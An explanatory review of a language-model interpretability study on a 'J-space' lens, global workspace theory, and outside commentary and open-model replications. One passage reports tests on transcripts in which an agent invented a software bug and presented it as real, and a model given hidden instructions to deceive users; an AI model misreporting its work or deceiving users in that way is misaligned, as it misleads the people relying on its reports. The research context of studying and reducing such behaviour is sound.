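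These results fit a division between automatic and flexible tasks, but the tasks the model did worse on also required it to produce an answer, while the others let it choose or copy one. Removing directions that promote words might make producing an answer harder, even though the researchers left the directions for the likeliest words in place. This is probably not the whole explanation, because most predictions of ordinary text changed little. The Spanish experiment is better evidence of selectivity because the model had to write in every task, and the swap affected only some of them.

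### Layers, capacity and connections

Gurnee and colleagues number a model's layers from 0 to 100, regardless of how many layers it has. Before about layer 38, the words the lens shows make little sense. From there to about layer 92, they often name ideas that persist from one token to the next. In the last few layers, they mostly match the token the model is about to produce.

The lens may find nothing in the early layers because it works poorly there, since an average linear effect may be a poor guide so far from the output. To test the boundary without the lens, the researchers blended the input vectors for two countries in different proportions and put the result in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, activations shifted gradually as the proportions changed. From about layer 38, they stayed close to those for one country or the other and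 switched abruptly between them. Something important therefore changes near that layer, but earlier layers may still contain information the model could report.

About 25 lens directions are typically active at once in the middle layers, but they represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of those it had already read were prominent in the lens at any comma, and only one or two at a single layer. When all 80 words in a list belonged to one category, nearly all of them soon appeared in the lens, including words the model had not yet reached. The model seems to have represented the category through its members. When a list switched from animals to colours, the animals largely disappeared from the lens after a single colour.

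The researchers also looked for the broad connections that a workspace would need. They sent vectors of equal length through the layers of neurons that process each token. In the middle of the network, these layers amplified lens directions roughly ten times as much as random directions, but showed no such extra amplification for the directions that individual neurons write to.

Some attention heads also specialise in copying J-space content from one token to another. When the researchers ablated the 1 per cent that did this best, the model reported a planted thought 9 per cent of the time, down from 54 per cent. Ablating the same number of random heads from the same layers did not reduce the rate. The targeted ablation changed the model's most likely next token at only 5 per cent of positions, so the damage was fairly specific.

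### How much the search criterion explains

The study partly answers Meno's question about how anyone could recognise a thing they have not defined. Gurnee and colleagues were able to start with one property of a workspace, that its contents can be reported, and the representations they found could have lacked the other four. This evidence is weaker if their search method was likely to find representations with all five properties anyway.

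The study's method may explain the broad connections it found. Anthropic invited outside experts to respond to the study and published their replies in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues). In one reply, Patrick Butlin and three other researchers who study the possibility of consciousness in AI point out that a method that selects directions for their effect on future words should find directions with large effects inside the network. These directions could be influential for many separate reasons, without belonging to a common system.

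The comparisons between J-space components and remainders have a similar weakness. The researchers chose the J-space for its influence on the model's words and then measured success by those words, so some advantage for the J-space was predictable.

The criterion explains much less about reasoning. The lens selects the "ant" direction because it makes the model more likely to say "ant", but that does not guarantee that the direction will also change an answer from 8 to 6. The criterion explains even less about selectivity. If lens directions simply had strong effects in general, swapping "Spanish" for "French" would also have disrupted the continuation of the passage.

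The selectivity prediction, that automatic tasks bypass the J-space, is hard to test on new tasks. Gurnee and colleagues cannot reliably say in advance which tasks will need the J-space, and they suggest that one could define automatic tasks as those that do not need it. With that definition, the prediction could never fail. To test it, researchers would need to classify tasks beforehand, perhaps by how much practice a model has had with them or whether it must combine facts in a new way.

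The researchers also predicted that if a model reasons with representations of what it might say, changing what it would say when asked to reflect should change its behaviour even when nobody asks. They took 10,000 unfinished tasks, added a question inviting Haiku 4.5 to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical principles relevant to the task. They then tested it, without asking it to reflect, on transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug. On a scale from 0 (openly admitting the invention) to 1 (presenting the bug as real), its average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's score unchanged.

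This is good evidence that the training worked largely through those directions. It is weaker evidence for a workspace because researchers could have arrived at the same experiment from various theories about language models, as Nanda notes in another reply. In a second test, the model had hidden instructions to deceive users, and removing the relevant directions reversed only slightly more than half of the improvement.

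### A workspace or a shared working memory

Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, thinks the study provides very strong evidence of a "cognitive space" that holds intermediate results. He takes no firm position on whether it resembles a global workspace. His own explanation is that a network solving a problem in several steps must store the early results somewhere, and if many later parts may need the same result, it is efficient to store each concept in a consistent direction. Programmers similarly give different parts of a program a common format for exchanging data.

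This simpler account predicts that concepts such as "spider" will take part in reasoning and that "France" will be reusable. It also allows for specialised circuits that bypass the common format. It does not require sudden ignition or competition for a limited workspace, so researchers who want to distinguish the two accounts should test for those features. Henson similarly recommended looking for tasks on which rival theories disagree.

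Butlin and colleagues separate three increasingly strong claims. The first is that a model has a set of representations it can report and reason with. The second is that these form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and how it affects the rest of the network. The third is that the stream is a workspace as the theory describes it, which connects specialised modules, has limited capacity and admits new content partly according to what it already contains. They find strong evidence for the first claim and suggestive but incomplete evidence for the second. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the study does not establish that the rest of the model consists of specialised modules.

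Researchers also cannot say whether the contents of the J-space compete, because they do not know how information enters it. In the list experiments, new topics replace old ones, but a shared memory that simply tracks the current topic would do the same.

Other theories of consciousness also fit some of the results. According to higher-order theories, a state becomes conscious when the system also represents itself as being in that state. The line lengths that affected the model's writing without being available for report may support this view. According to attention schema theory, a system reports a simplified model of its own attention, and words such as "thinking" and "focused" appeared in the lens during the copying task. Recurrent processing theory requires later stages to feed back to earlier ones, so it appears to exclude a single pass through a transformer. Dehaene and Naccache accept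 that some rival theories fit the findings, but argue that those theories gave researchers fewer concrete instructions about what to look for.

### Missing ignition and missing loops

Dehaene and Naccache call the study a landmark in consciousness research. In their version of the theory, a conscious machine must be able to make selected information available for flexible use and to monitor its own states. They think the J-space meets the first requirement, but they see only preliminary evidence for the second.

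Part of that evidence comes from telling a model not to think about a concept while it copies a sentence. The concept usually appeared in the lens anyway. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93 per cent of trials and "damn" in 82 per cent, up from 17 and 30 per cent before Anthropic trained the model to act as an assistant. Neither appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. The model may have detected its own failure, but the prohibition itself could also have produced these words, and Gurnee and colleagues did not distinguish between these explanations.

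Dehaene and Naccache also list several differences from the brain. Their first draft said the study had not shown ignition, a competitive, all-or-nothing entry into the workspace. Anthropic later added the experiment with blended country names, which found the abrupt switch Dehaene and Naccache were looking for. They still think ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated". The switch occurred in the activations as a whole, though somewhat sooner in the J-space, so it may reflect how networks classify ambiguous inputs rather than entry into a workspace.

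The most basic difference is recurrence. Loops between brain regions keep a thought active, whereas information in a transformer passes through each layer once per token. Dehaene and Naccache suggest two partial substitutes. Successive layers can carry out successive steps, as in the arithmetic example, and the model can reread the text it has written. Neither lets the model continue a thought indefinitely without producing more tokens.

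They also proposed adapting tests that neuroscientists use on people. In one, a person has to link two events separated by a short gap, which seems to require conscious access. The version for Claude used lists in which the first word determined the last. For example, a list that began with "violin" always ended with "river". In preliminary results, suppressing the J-space made the last word harder to predict when other words separated it from the first, but not when the two were adjacent. The theory predicts this pattern, but it would also appear if suppression mainly harmed difficult tasks. A control that removed equally strong directions from outside the J-space would help distinguish these explanations.

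In another test, the model had to either name or avoid a concept that a passage implied. For example, a passage about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower implies France. Removing the "France" direction from the early part of the workspace hardly affected how well the model named the country, but made the model about five times as likely to fail when it had to name a different country. Removing the direction from later layers made "France" less likely under both instructions. The same concept can therefore have different functions at different depths, which a single list of the J-space's contents would not show.

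### What single words leave out

The lens has one direction for each token, so it works poorly for ideas that take several tokens to express. "Prompt injection", an attempt to slip instructions to a model through the text it reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and a researcher has to recognise that they belong together. Some important ideas may have no short name. Gurnee and colleagues have extended the method to phrases, but expect that others can improve it.

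A list of words also omits how the ideas relate. The words "dog", "man" and "bite" could describe a dog biting a man or a man biting a dog. Butlin and colleagues suggest that a model might have separate representations for a dog that acts and a dog that is acted on, and that the lens would show both as "dog". The study therefore gives evidence that certain concepts share a role, but little evidence about how the model combines them into a thought.

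Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, found a hint of what researchers may miss by looking only at English tokens. They studied Qwen 3.6 27B, whose vocabulary includes whole Chinese phrases as single tokens. Phrases meaning "what does this mean" appeared in the lens when the model read puns, poems, crossword clues and other ambiguous text. Pushing activations away from the directions for these phrases made the model worse at recognising puns and requests for wordplay. Nanda suggests that the phrases mark an operation the model is about to perform, rather than a fact it has stored. He describes the finding as preliminary, because the phrases might only signal confusion and the intervention might have damaged the model in other ways.

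Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the lens called the J++ lens. It sorts a layer's activations into clusters, calculates a separate Jacobian for each and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard clusters that give poor results. The J++ lens finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, which suggests that the original J-space was only an approximation. Estimates such as 25 active directions or a tenth of the variance may therefore change as the method improves.

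### Repeating the tests on open models

Only Anthropic can run the full set of experiments on Claude, so outside researchers have turned to models with published weights. *J-Space* (2026) applies the lens to a small Gemma model reading a phrase about the animal that spins webs. The lens's top word was "spiders" at layers 22 to 24 of 34, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. The experiment repeats the reading but not the swap, so it does not show that the model used the concept. *JLence* reimplements the method and its experiments on a Mac, using four Qwen and Gemma models. *jspace lenses* supplies ready-made lenses for five open models.

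Nanda's team ran a broader test on Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 passages to calculate the lens. Swaps had a weak effect on what the model reported, and the team had moderate success in getting it to hold a concept in mind. The middle layers formed two or three overlapping bands instead of one clear block. Tests involving several languages and spelling mistakes worked, but those on poetry and arithmetic did not. Nanda thinks the weaker model or mistakes in the team's experiments could explain these failures.

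The results on questions with an intermediate step are harder to interpret. Swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer worked better. In a question whose answer is Paris, the model could combine a general direction for things connected with France and another for capital cities, and arrive at Paris in one step, without first identifying France and then looking up its capital. Swapping "France" for "China" would then change the answer without replacing an intermediate step.

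In Claude, swapping the intermediate concept worked earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which is evidence against this explanation. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy to require two separate steps. Harder questions, with intermediate concepts less closely related to their answers, would test whether open models also reason this way.
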